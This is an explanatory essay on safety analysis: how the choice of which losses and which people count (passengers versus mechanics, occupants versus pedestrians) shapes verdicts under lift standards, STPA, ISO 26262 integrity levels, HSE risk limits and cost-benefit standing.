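# Whose Harms Count in Safety Analysis: How the Definition of Loss Decides What Is Acceptable

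## What loss, harm and acceptable risk mean

In a safety analysis, engineers work out how a product could do damage, how likely and how bad that damage would be, and whether the danger left after precautions is small enough to accept. They do this for lifts, aircraft, chemical plants, cars and, more recently, AI systems. First, somebody has to decide which outcomes the analysis should prevent. The engineers judge the product only against those outcomes, so it can pass and still injure someone they never considered. The car is the best-known case. Its makers and the courts have at times left out pedestrians and at other times the people inside the car. Regulators and companies now face the same choice over automated vehicles and other AI systems. The vocabulary is easier to learn from a simpler product, such as a passenger lift.

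### The terms, applied to a lift

A *loss* is an outcome that the analysis is meant to prevent because someone with a stake in it finds it unacceptable. For a lift, one loss is a person falling down the shaft. *Harm* is damage to a person's body, health or other interests, such as the broken bones or death that result from the fall. Many standards restrict the word to physical injury.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. An elevator door that is open when the elevator isn't there is a hazard. It hurts nobody in an empty office, but it may kill someone who walks up to it carrying a large box that blocks their view. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe the same sequence for a self-driving car in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*. The hazard stays latent until the car fails to slow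 down near a pedestrian, and it leads to a loss only if nobody brings the situation under control.

*Severity* is how bad the harm is, and *risk* combines the probability of a loss with its severity. The standard account of that probability comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who draft safety standards. In this account, the probability depends on how often the dangerous event happens, how much people are exposed to it, and what chance they have of avoiding or limiting the harm.

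Suppose, using invented figures, that a lift's landing door stands open over an empty shaft once in ten years. On one in twenty of those occasions, somebody walks up to it before the caretaker closes it, and half of those people fail to notice in time and fall. Multiplying 1/10 by 1/20 by 1/2 gives one fall in 400 years. A mechanic also works in the shaft four times a year, with a one in 400 chance of falling on each visit, which adds one fall every 100 years. For the same lift, an engineer who counts only passengers will report one fall in 400 years, and an engineer who also counts the mechanic will report one in 80.

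Someone has to choose the units in which severity is measured. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for engineers who analyse accidents, defines severity as an amount of harm in agreed units, such as numbers of deaths or the replacement cost of property. Risk is then the expected value of that amount, an idea that goes back to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. The glossary allows risk to be a row of separate figures. Its worked example lists $30 million of property damage, 10 human deaths, 500 animal deaths and three extinct species, without converting them to a common unit. But if the analysts made no entry for a kind of damage, it gets no figure, however much of it occurs.

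The last term is the *acceptance criterion*, the rule that a risk must satisfy for the product to be called acceptable. For the lift, it might be a limit on the expected number of falls in a year. ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" risk as a synonym of "acceptable" risk and define it as the level that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. The level also depends on cost and suitability for purpose, and the two bodies want it reviewed when better technology becomes affordable. An unchanged lift that passed fifty years ago may therefore fail today, because the acceptable level depends on more than the lift itself.

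### What "safe" leaves open

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Calling a lift safe therefore means that certain losses, to certain people, are rare or mild enough under some criterion. The guide also warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. It advises drafters to avoid the word where they can and name the objective instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip-resistant floor covering" rather than "safe floor covering".

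The advice is useful because the buyer can often tell from the replacement word which loss the maker had in mind. Slip-resistant feet on an aluminium ladder protect the climber against one kind of fall. They don't protect a climber who touches a power line, or a person on the pavement when a tin of paint slides off the top step.

Some specialists define safety without any threshold. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, defines it as the absence of losses, and her examples of losses include death, injury, pollution, a damaged reputation and a late product launch. Her method of hazard analysis, STPA, begins with a list of losses. On her definition a single loss makes a system unsafe, whereas on the ISO/IEC definition a system can be safe even if it occasionally kills someone. Both definitions can be applied only after someone has listed the losses or harms that count.

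People who work on the same product can hold different definitions for years without finding out. Nolte and colleagues say that "safety" and "risk" have no fixed meaning in everyday speech, so engineers, regulators and the public can all agree that automated vehicles must be safe while each group means something different. Engineers mostly use "safety" in a relative sense, in which some risk always remains. Dictionaries and much of the public lean towards an absolute sense, in which a safe person is not at risk.

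German rules for automated vehicles contain both an absolute and a relative standard. Under one clause, the authorities must withdraw a vehicle's permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, no vehicle on a public road could meet that standard. Under another, they may approve an operating area if the vehicle does not endanger people significantly beyond the ordinary risk of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues argue that such wording leaves manufacturers unsure what the law requires of them, which seems right. Adopting only the relative standard would not end the confusion, because two people can accept that some risk remains and still disagree about which losses count. One may consider only deaths, while the other also includes blocked streets.

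### Who can be hurt

A product can harm roughly four classes of people. *Users* are the people it serves, and in a vehicle they are *occupants*, whether or not they drive. *Operators and workers* run, build, repair or clean the product. A *third party* neither uses nor operates the product but is close enough for it to harm them, as a pedestrian is to a car. The *wider public* is people further away whom nobody could name in advance, and the product affects them through the air, the water or the running of a town.

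For the lift, these are the passenger, the mechanic on top of the car, and the tenant who always takes the stairs but passes the landing doors every morning. The wider public hardly matters for a lift, but it matters a great deal for a chemical plant. The glossary's example of a restricted risk is the risk to inhabitants within ten miles of such a plant.

The classes differ in what people get from the product and in what they can do about the danger. The passenger takes a small risk and gets a ride, while the mechanic gets wages, training and a harness. The tenant on the stairs gets none of these and probably doesn't know that the door lock is worn. ISO/IEC point out that an employer can control risk through training, procedures and protective equipment, but that often nobody can do so in a home or a public space. Risk also differs among users, and ISO/IEC single out *vulnerable consumers*,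 who are at greater risk because of age, literacy, or physical or mental condition. A person can also change class quickly, as when the mechanic finishes work and rides down to the lobby as a passenger.

Standards do not always keep to these labels. ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), the current international standard for new lifts, lists two groups to be safeguarded, users (including maintenance and inspection staff) and people at the landings and outside the shaft whom the lift can affect. A reader who took "users" to mean only passengers would misjudge the coverage. The ISO/IEC guide treats bystanders as a kind of user. Its procedure begins with identifying the likely users, "including vulnerable consumers and others affected by the product", but a few steps later the drafter estimates the risk to "the affected user group", and a hurried drafter could easily overlook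 bystanders.

A standard can also list people among those it protects without giving them a say in drafting it. The final draft of the same lift standard, ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2025), names manufacturers, health and safety bodies, employers, employees, service firms and consumers as the groups that had the chance to take part in drafting. People who only walk past the landing have no group of their own. They depend on a regulator or an accident-prevention body to speak for them, which it may well do.

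### Three ways a harm drops out

Analysts count a harm only if their analysis covers the person harmed, the kind of damage, and the way it came about. Lift standards provide an example of a harm excluded on each of these grounds.

The simplest way to omit a harm from a safety analysis is to exclude the person who suffers it. ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2019), the edition that the 2026 standard replaced, excludes safety during the transport, erection, repair and dismantling of lifts, though it suggests that it could serve as a basis for addressing it. The analysis therefore covers an inspector who falls down the shaft after the lift is installed, but not a fitter who falls down it during installation.

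The second omission concerns the kind of damage counted. The 2019 standard also leaves out noise and vibration, on the ground that they do not reach levels harmful to the safe use and maintenance of the lift. That is reasonable for passengers and mechanics, but less relevant to someone whose bedroom wall backs onto the machine room. The standard protects people in the area around the machinery, including this person, but does not count their lost sleep as damage. The introduction also lists information about noise among the matters that ISO assumed the customer and supplier had already agreed on. The person in the bedroom would have no part in that agreement unless they were also the customer.

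Even the most general definitions of harm have changed over time in which kinds of damage they count. ISO (1999), a machinery standard, still used the ISO/IEC guide's 1990 definition, which covered injury and damage to health or property. The guide's next edition added the environment, and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical" before "injury". Specialists in automated driving now disagree about how much more to include. Philip Koopman and William Widen, as Nolte and colleagues report, proposed a broad notion of loss that includes harm to animals and wider negative effects on society. Nolte and colleagues would rather extend "harm" itself to cover the violation of things people value, such as mobility or respect for the law. The dispute is partly about words, but under both proposals a vehicle could do damage that counts without touching anyone.

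The third omission is harm from certain causes, which is the hardest to notice because the victim and the injury may both be ordinary. BSI's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods*, the British standards body's edition of a general set of ISO safety requirements for lifts, applies to lifts that people may foreseeably misuse, for instance by overloading them, "but not vandalized". A passenger's broken leg is therefore within scope if overloading caused it, but the same injury is out of scope if the cause was a door that a vandal had damaged.

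Car safety is divided in the same way, on a larger scale. ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers cases in which everything works as built but the design cannot cope with the situation, and a third standard covers malicious attacks. A pedestrian's injury may therefore fall under any of three analyses, depending on what went wrong inside the vehicle, and nobody may have looked for a cause that fits none of them. Leveson avoids part of this problem by treating intentional and unintentional losses together.

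These omissions need different fixes, so it helps to know which one has occurred. For example, if an analysis excludes injuries caused by hackers, adding pedestrians to its list of persons will still leave out a pedestrian injured by a hacker.

### Why engineers draw limits at all

An omission is not in itself a mistake, because an analysis without limits never ends. In the fall down the shaft, the door opened because the lock was worn, the lock was worn because an inspector missed a visit, the inspector missed it because the firm was short of staff, and the firm was short of staff because of the price at which it had won the contract. Each explanation is true, and after each we can ask why again. The glossary *Definitions and Terminology* therefore includes a *stopping rule*, an explicit criterion for when to stop asking, and a second rule for choosing a finite list of possible factors,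 since nobody has the resources to check every object in the world. The result depends on these rules, so two competent analysts with different stopping rules will give different causal accounts of the same accident.

Definitions need limits for a similar reason. If a hazard were any state of a system that could combine with some plausible state of its surroundings to cause an accident, a routine airline flight would be a hazard because the aircraft might meet a storm, as the glossary's commentary points out. Listing every flight as a hazard would not help anyone make flying safer.

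Limits also let specialists divide the work, since one standard can cover what another leaves out. ISO's *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks* (2009), a standard method for assessing lift risks, requires the team to define its subject as precisely as possible before looking for dangers, including whether the lift is in a public building or a private house and which people the assessment concerns. The 2026 lift standard contains no additional requirements for lifts exposed to vandalism, but a separate standard in iTeh's catalogue *M/549* grades lifts by the level of vandalism expected, starting with an enclosed lift in a shopping centre where nobody is watching. A passenger there loses nothing by this division, provided that whoever ordered the lift also asked for the second standard.

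It is useful to ask whether the drafters stated a limit, whether their reason for it holds for the people it affects, and whether anyone else covers what they left out. Drafters leave limits unstated more often than one might expect. ISO (2004) compared lift safety standards from Europe, North America, Japan and Australia. It reported that all lift standards rest on assumptions their drafters took as true without proof, and that no standard clearly spelled those assumptions out, although the European one had begun to list some of them by 1998. One of the assumptions ISO examined concerned imprudent acts by users, which bears on how much imprudent behaviour designers plan for.

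## How the list of losses shapes the rest of the analysis

Users of Leveson's method, STPA, start by listing losses, then label every later result with the earlier result it came from. These labels lead back to the list, which makes it easy to see what happens when a loss is missing from it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the procedure in a handbook for engineers.

### From losses to requirements in STPA

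To draw up the list, the analysts identify the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. Leveson and Thomas give users, producers, customers and operators as examples of stakeholders, followed by "etc." Passers-by are covered only by the "etc.", although the first sample loss, "loss of life or injury to people", is broad enough to include anyone. Leveson and Thomas also allow any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. The method therefore lets analysts include harm to anyone, but the people who write the list may still leave some people out.

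Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document any losses that they explicitly exclude. For example, if analysts write that they excluded injury to people outside a van because the yard is closed to pedestrians, a reviewer can visit the yard to check. The advice can't help with a loss that nobody thought of. A listed loss may also get little attention, because analysts may rank the losses and can then rank every later result by the losses it refers to.

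The analysts next list the hazards and note which losses each one can lead to. One of the handbook's hazards is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, which can lead to injury, damage to the aircraft and dissatisfied customers. A hazard has to be something the designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't choose the wind or move the nearby city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a *constraint*. For the aircraft, the constraint is that it must keep its distance from other objects on the ground. They can also add constraints on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

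The analysts also draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. For the aircraft's brakes, the flight crew arms an electronic control unit, the unit commands the wheel brakes, and signals such as wheel speed travel back to the unit. The analysts use the diagram to look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, the unit might fail to brake after landing even though the crew has armed it.

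Finally, *loss scenarios* explain why this might happen. On a wet runway, the wheels may slide over the water and turn too slowly, so the unit doesn't detect touchdown, treats the aircraft as still airborne and doesn't brake. Engineers can write a requirement to prevent this, and explain why it exists by tracing it back through the missing brake command and the aircraft's failure to slow down to the injury on the first list.

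Leveson and Thomas point out that the control structure and the search for unsafe control actions work the same way whether the subject is safety, security or privacy. The difference is in the list of losses. Even a short list can lead to a great deal of work later in the analysis. A study of accelerator controls in electric vehicles, published by the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2020), used STPA alongside two older methods and arrived at seven safety goals for the vehicle and 202 requirements for the system.

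The procedure does give analysts a chance to correct the list of losses. If they find an important unsafe control action that fits none of their hazards, Leveson and Thomas tell them to consider adding a hazard. But each hazard has to lead to a listed loss, so the analysts may have to revise the list of losses too, and they will do that only if someone thinks the uncounted injury is important.

### A delivery van analysed twice

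Suppose a depot orders a delivery van with an electronic unit that can brake the van automatically in reverse. The yard has loading bays, parked vans and people walking about with parcels. Two teams apply STPA to the van. The first lists "injury to occupants" as its only loss, and the second lists "injury to people". The table shows what each team writes about the van reversing over a person.

| Step | Loss: injury to occupants | Loss: injury to people |
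|---|---|---|
| Hazard | None, since nobody in the van suffers an injury | The van comes too close to a person while moving |
| Constraint | None | The van must keep a minimum distance from people while moving |
| Control structure | No signal needed about people behind the van | The braking unit receives a signal about people behind the van |
| Unsafe control action | None | The unit does not brake while the van reverses towards a person |
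| Loss scenario | None | The rear sensor misses a worker crouching to pick up a parcel |
| Requirement | None | The sensor must detect a crouching adult at a stated distance |

Both teams have followed the handbook. A reviewer who checked the first team's reasoning step by step would find no error, because the only thing wrong is the definition of loss it starts from.

The first team would still consider reversing, because backing hard into a loading bay could injure the driver. It would list hitting solid objects as a hazard and might well ask for a rear sensor, which may happen to detect people too. But the team has no reason to make the van brake at speeds too low to hurt a driver wearing a seat belt, even though a van can crush someone at walking pace. If the purchasing department later finds a cheaper sensor that detects walls but not people, the first team's requirements would allow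 it.

People sometimes get more reliable protection because an accident that hurts them also causes another loss on the list. If the analysts deleted injury from their losses, the analysis would still include the aircraft hazard above, because an aircraft that hits a fuel truck is expensive to repair. A van that runs over a person may need no repair, so the analysis might then leave that hazard out.

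The omission also affects how large the risk appears. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. The first team has no constraint about people behind the van, so its van can count as low-risk by this measure no matter how many of those people it hits.

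### What five standards count

The standard that engineers work to usually comes with a definition of harm or loss. Koopman and Widen (2024) collected definitions from several standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. The table uses their summaries for every row except ISO/IEC Guide 51, the *Safety aspects* guide described earlier.

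| Standard | Subject | People | Property | Environment | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of vehicle electronics | Yes | No | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicles that work as built but cannot cope | Yes | No | No | No |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles as whole systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Drafting of safety standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
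| MIL-STD-882E | US military systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |

None of the five definitions limits "people" to occupants or users, so the first team could not have taken its list from any of them. The definitions differ in which kinds of damage they count. If the van backs over the depot's dog, that is a loss in its own right under UL 4600, but under Guide 51 or the American military standard somebody might have to argue that the dog is property for it to count. A definition can also be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Def Stan 00-56, a British military standard in Koopman and Widen's appendix, counts only harm to people but includes psychological injury, so it would cover a worker whom the van pinned to a wall and left shaken but otherwise unhurt.

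A standard's scope can exclude people whom its definition of harm includes. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that covers hazard analysis, does not address electronic systems designed specially for drivers with disabilities. The previous edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, so it would have excluded the delivery van.

A standard's scope can also exclude some causes of harm. The 2018 edition covers fire, radiation and similar hazards only if a malfunction directly causes them. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, excludes hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. If a laser scanner on the van works exactly as designed and hurts a passerby's eye, that injury falls outside both documents, although both are about injury to people. The introduction to the current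 ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) requires the absence of unreasonable risk from "every hazard" associated with the intended function. But it defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and Koopman and Widen report that the standard takes its definitions of safety and risk from ISO 26262, so a crushed fence would not count as a harm.

### How integrity levels treat a slow reverse

STPA is a worst-case method, so the second team didn't have to show that people often stand behind the van. ISO 26262 requires engineers to estimate how often they do. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes the process. Engineers define the system, identify its hazards, and rate each hazardous event (a hazard combined with a driving situation) for severity, exposure and controllability. Together, the three ratings determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL. The lowest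 result is QM, for "quality management", and an event rated QM gets no safety goal. The levels above it rise from A to D, and *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that higher levels require more rigorous development.

Severity runs from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3, with higher numbers being worse. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes S0 as no injuries and S3 as fatal injuries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes S1 as light to moderate injuries and S2 as severe or life-threatening injuries that the victim will probably survive. The sum of the three numbers determines the ASIL. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A sum of six or less gives no ASIL, and neither does a zero on any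 scale.

Suppose a fault makes the van creep backwards at walking pace. For the people inside, a team might rate the severity S0 because nobody gets hurt, which means no ASIL and no safety goal. If the team worries about a sore neck when the van bumps a wall, it might choose S1, E3 and C2, which add up to six and still give no ASIL. For a person standing behind the van, the severity is S3. With the same exposure and controllability, the total is eight, which is ASIL B. These ratings are illustrative, but the fault and the speed are the same in each case, and the team has a safety goal to meet only if it counts harm to people behind the van.

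Controllability depends on whose reactions the team considers. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes it as the ability of an average driver to avoid the harm. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that the driver is usually but not always the one who has to react, since a pedestrian might jump out of the way. A worker crouching over a parcel probably won't. If the van has no driver, the controllability rating generally rises to C3, and the ratings for the same slow reverse then add up to nine, which is ASIL C.

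Counting the person behind the van does not guarantee a safety goal either. A team might choose E2 if it thinks the yard is usually empty, and S2 if it expects the victim to survive. With C2, the ratings add up to six, so there is no safety goal for that person. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development according to ISO* (2020) points out that ISO 26262 leaves the ratings to the skill and judgement of experts, and that different experts, or the same expert on different occasions, rate the same event differently.

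ISO 26262's definitions seem to require the team to consider people behind the van. The standard defines harm as injury to "persons" and severity as the extent of harm to "one or more individuals", without specifying where they are. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) reads the definition as covering cyclists, pedestrians and the occupants of other vehicles. On its own, "one or more individuals" might let a careless team consider only the driver. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development according to ISO* reports a stricter rule from the 2018 edition, under which engineers determine severity by evaluating the potential harm to each person at risk.

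How strictly that binds a company depends on where the wording appears, because ISO states in the 2011 edition that text marked "NOTE" or "EXAMPLE" is guidance and not a requirement. But the definitions apply throughout, and they don't support rating only harm to occupants. This seems consistent with practice. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* gives the loss of a rear-view camera as an example of ASIL B, and that failure mostly endangers people outside the car.

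A gap is more likely earlier in the work, when engineers list the events they will rate. If nobody lists "creeping backwards with a person behind", it will not be rated, because the rules about severity apply only to listed events.

### Koopman and Widen's wider definitions

Koopman and Widen don't think it would work to keep the existing wording and teach engineers to read it generously. They argue that a company that cares mainly about compliance has a strong incentive to choose whichever reading of a definition makes compliance cheapest, and that training courses won't change that. They also think a standard should state what it means without needing a separate guide to interpretation.

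This argument is based on incentives and doesn't include a documented case of a company doing it. Fear of lawsuits and recalls gives companies some reason to read definitions more widely. Still, they have the opportunity to read them narrowly, because ISO 26262 defines a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent, which the company writes. If the company specifies a sensor for objects over a metre tall, a sensor that misses a crouching worker has not malfunctioned. An ISO 21448 analysis should catch that case as an insufficient specification, but only if somebody also carries one out.

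Koopman and Widen therefore propose new definitions. A *loss* becomes any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself, property or the environment; injury or death of people or animals; and "negative societal externalities", meaning costs that fall on the rest of society. For example, stalled robotaxis may delay a fire engine without touching anyone. An adverse outcome is a loss even if somebody else was to blame. Some kinds of loss may get a very low severity, but they stay in the analysis.

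The proposed definition of *risk* combines the probability of a loss with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. It also adds something new by covering patterns of losses as well as single ones. Suppose the van's sensor often misses wheelchair users, and the van bumps them gently. A team rating each bump separately might give them all a low severity. Under the proposed definition, the team can also consider that the bumps keep happening to the same group.

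A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. In STPA, analysts derive constraints from hazards, but in Koopman and Widen's scheme a stakeholder can impose one directly. For example, if a car rolled slowly through stop signs when the junction looked clear, and this reduced rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen would still expect people to find the car unacceptable because it breaks traffic law by design. A constraint can rule the car out without anyone having to prove that it raises the number of injuries. A system is acceptable in their scheme when it meets all its safety constraints. They note that engineers must therefore identify the stakeholders whom losses might affect, which goes further than the "etc." in the STPA handbook.

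### The case for narrower definitions

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 might reasonably keep its more restrictive terms if a team using the wider ones can still conform to it. Specialists can divide the work, as with the lift standards, and ISO notes in the 2018 edition that other safety standards can complement ISO 26262.

Narrow definitions are also easier to apply consistently. The severity classes in ISO 26262 cover only injuries, not property damage or delays to emergency vehicles. A committee that added such losses would have to decide how much property damage is as severe as a broken leg, or else keep a separate scale for each kind of loss. Experts already disagree about the existing ratings, and they would probably disagree more about societal externalities.

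Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards for the whole system, because people find a long list hard to review and overlook what is missing from it. Koopman and Widen themselves think that a vehicle maker usually lacks the resources to analyse every hazard in the wider system of roads and emergency services. That is partly why they prefer simple rules of behaviour, such as pulling out of the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on.

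These are good reasons for leaving some kinds of damage and some causes to another analysis, as long as somebody does that analysis, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out people. Engineers can use the same severity scale to rate a broken leg whether the injured person is the driver or the worker behind the van, and counting the worker added only one hazard to the second team's list.

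## From counted losses to a verdict

Once analysts have decided which losses to count, they need a rule that turns those losses into a yes or a no. A simple rule adds up the risks and compares the total with a limit. Let C be the set of groups that the analysts count. For each group g in C, they multiply the probability of harm, p, by its severity, s, and then add the results:

R(C) = Σ p(g) × s(g), over every group g in C

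The product passes if R(C) is below a fixed limit or below the product's benefit. To compare harm with benefit, analysts have to express both in the same units, usually money.

Suppose the limit for the lift described earlier is one fall in 100 years, and every fall is equally severe. The lift passes if C contains only passengers (one fall in 400 years) but fails if C also contains the mechanic (one in 80 years).

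Probabilities and severities are never negative, so adding a group can raise the total but can't lower it. Leaving a group out can therefore only help a product stay under a fixed limit. When engineers compare two products, leaving a group out can favour either one.

### Two designs for one car

Suppose a car maker must choose between designs A and B and can forecast how many people each would kill in a year. Its engineers later revise B to make it less dangerous to pedestrians. The figures are invented.

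| Deaths per year | Occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Design B | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Design B, revised | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The maker will prefer the original B if it counts only occupants, since B kills four fewer of them than A, but it will prefer A if it counts everyone, since A kills one fewer person in total. Both calculations are correct for the same cars.

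The revised B also causes one fewer death a year than A in total, because it kills four fewer occupants but three more pedestrians. A regulator that forbids any change that makes a group worse off would not let the maker replace A with the revised B. The replacement would be allowed under a rule that considers only total harm, such as positive risk balance, the criterion that an automated vehicle should cause less total harm than human drivers do.

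Adding the deaths together is easier to defend when the same people are in both groups. If everyone in a town drove and walked about equally, the revised B would lower everyone's risk, and they would all have a reason to want it. But a child who walks to school and whose parents don't own a car would face only the added risk.

The rule against making any group worse off is awkward too, because it favours whichever design came first. If the revised B were already on sale, the rule would forbid the maker from replacing it with A, because four more occupants would die. Somebody therefore has to choose which design to use as the starting point.

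### Weighting some deaths more heavily

The maker could keep a single total but give some deaths more weight than others. Let w be the weight of a pedestrian's death when an occupant's death counts as 1. Design A then scores 10 + 4w and the revised B scores 6 + 7w. The scores are equal when w is 4/3, and A has the lower score when w is higher. Someone who thinks killing a pedestrian is 1.5 times as bad as killing an occupant should therefore choose A, while someone who thinks the two deaths equally bad should choose the revised B.

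Leaving pedestrians out gives the same result as setting w to zero. The original B beats A at any weight below 0.8. Writing the omission as a weight is useful because an analyst will probably have to defend an explicit zero, but may never have to defend having forgotten pedestrians.

The weights are hard to agree on. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, including hazards that cause wide public concern. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) notes that adding or comparing the risks from such hazards may require weights that are not generally agreed. Its examples are the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, and the fear of harming future generations irreversibly. Without agreed weights, a regulator can still set a separate limit for each group, as HSE does.

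### Limits for groups and for individuals

HSE sorts the criteria that regulators use into three pure types. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by limiting the risk to any individual, whatever the benefits. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the value of the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

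HSE thinks that none of the three types of criteria works everywhere. Equity-based limits may lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based criteria put no upper limit on anyone's risk. Technology-based criteria could require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory.

HSE therefore combines them in what it calls the tolerability of risk framework. HSE treats a risk above an upper boundary as unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and a risk below a lower boundary as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk between the two boundaries for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. The framework came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield reported on the inquiry in 1986 and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable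 risk to workers and the public.

HSE sets the upper boundary at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public whom others expose to a risk for society's benefit. The lower boundary is one in a million for both groups. A yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 could therefore be tolerable for a fitter at a chemical plant but unacceptable for the family across the road. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense.

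Suppose we apply the public limit to the two car designs, with 200,000 people riding in the cars and 50,000 walking near them. With design A, an average occupant has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in a year and an average pedestrian has a 1 in 12,500 chance, so both groups are within the limit. The revised B improves the occupant's chance to about 1 in 33,000 but worsens the pedestrian's to about 1 in 7,100, which is over the limit. Under this rule we would choose A, even though it would cause one more death a year than the revised B.

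HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. Construction workers in Britain died at a rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, and workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing) at 1 in 12,984. Both averages would have met even the stricter limit for the public.

An average can also hide a group at much higher risk than the rest. Between 1994 and 1999, the average yearly risk of death from gas across the British population was 1 in 1,510,000, below the one-in-a-million boundary. But some landlords were skipping safety checks on gas heaters to save a small sum, and their tenants, often young people, were at greater risk than the average. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. An analyst who calculated the risk for these tenants alone would have found a higher figure from the same accidents.

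Risk assessors usually work with a *hypothetical person*, an invented person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who is always at home in the nearest house. This avoids averaging the risk over people who live far away, but the assessors have to decide who that person is. For proposed buildings near chemical plants, HSE applies somewhat different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes than to ordinary housing, because the people in them are more vulnerable.

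The limit may also depend on how much it would cost to protect someone. HSE generally advises against a significant new housing development if the hypothetical resident's risk of death is above 10 in a million per year, which is a tenth of the general limit for the public. It treats new developments differently because refusing permission for unbuilt houses is relatively cheap, whereas reducing the danger to existing ones may be expensive. Two families can therefore face the same risk from a plant and get different verdicts if one lives in an existing house and the other would live in a new development.

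A limit on individual risk doesn't depend on how many people share the risk. Suppose that 100,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it. Everyone is well within the public limit, but the plant will kill one of them a year on average. *Societal risk*, which *Definitions and Terminology* defines as the expected harm without restriction to any person or group, would show this. HSE has a separate limit for one form of societal risk, the large accident. An accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

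### Standing: whose gains and losses enter the sum

When the rule compares harm with benefit, C has to cover the benefits too. In a *cost-benefit analysis*, economists add up a project's gains and losses in money, and they call a person's right to be counted in the sum *standing*. Dobes, in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, credits the term to two American policy scholars, who took it from the legal right to bring a case.

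In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) thought that economists had paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted. Their problem cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. They also distinguished several ways to give someone standing. A person may take part in the decision or have a representative they did not choose. Analysts may also count the person's preferences, or their welfare if they can't express any preferences.

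These forms of standing give people very different amounts of influence. An adult who buys a car expresses a preference about its safety by paying for it. A baby in the back seat can't express a preference, so only its welfare can be counted. A pedestrian usually has preferences about other people's cars but no say in buying them, and so depends on a regulator.

Whittington and MacRae concluded that economists cannot always settle questions of standing but should deal with them more openly. Two economists replied that existing principles could settle more of these questions. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to derive the answers from the method's existing value assumptions. According to Dobes, this led him to an approach that ignored national borders. Dobes reports that Whittington and MacRae (1990), in *Judgments about who has standing in cost-benefit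 analysis*, objected that such an analysis would be unworkable because the list of costs and benefits might be endless.

Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, argued that standing is simply a question of legal rights. On the strict version that Dobes describes, an American analysis would count only people with a right to go to court in the United States. If toxic emissions from an American factory harmed Canadians who could not sue there, the analysis would leave out their losses. This gives analysts a clear boundary, but people who already lack a legal remedy are then left out of the calculation too. It would be odd to treat a court's ruling that a manufacturer owes pedestrians nothing as evidence that their injuries are no loss to society.

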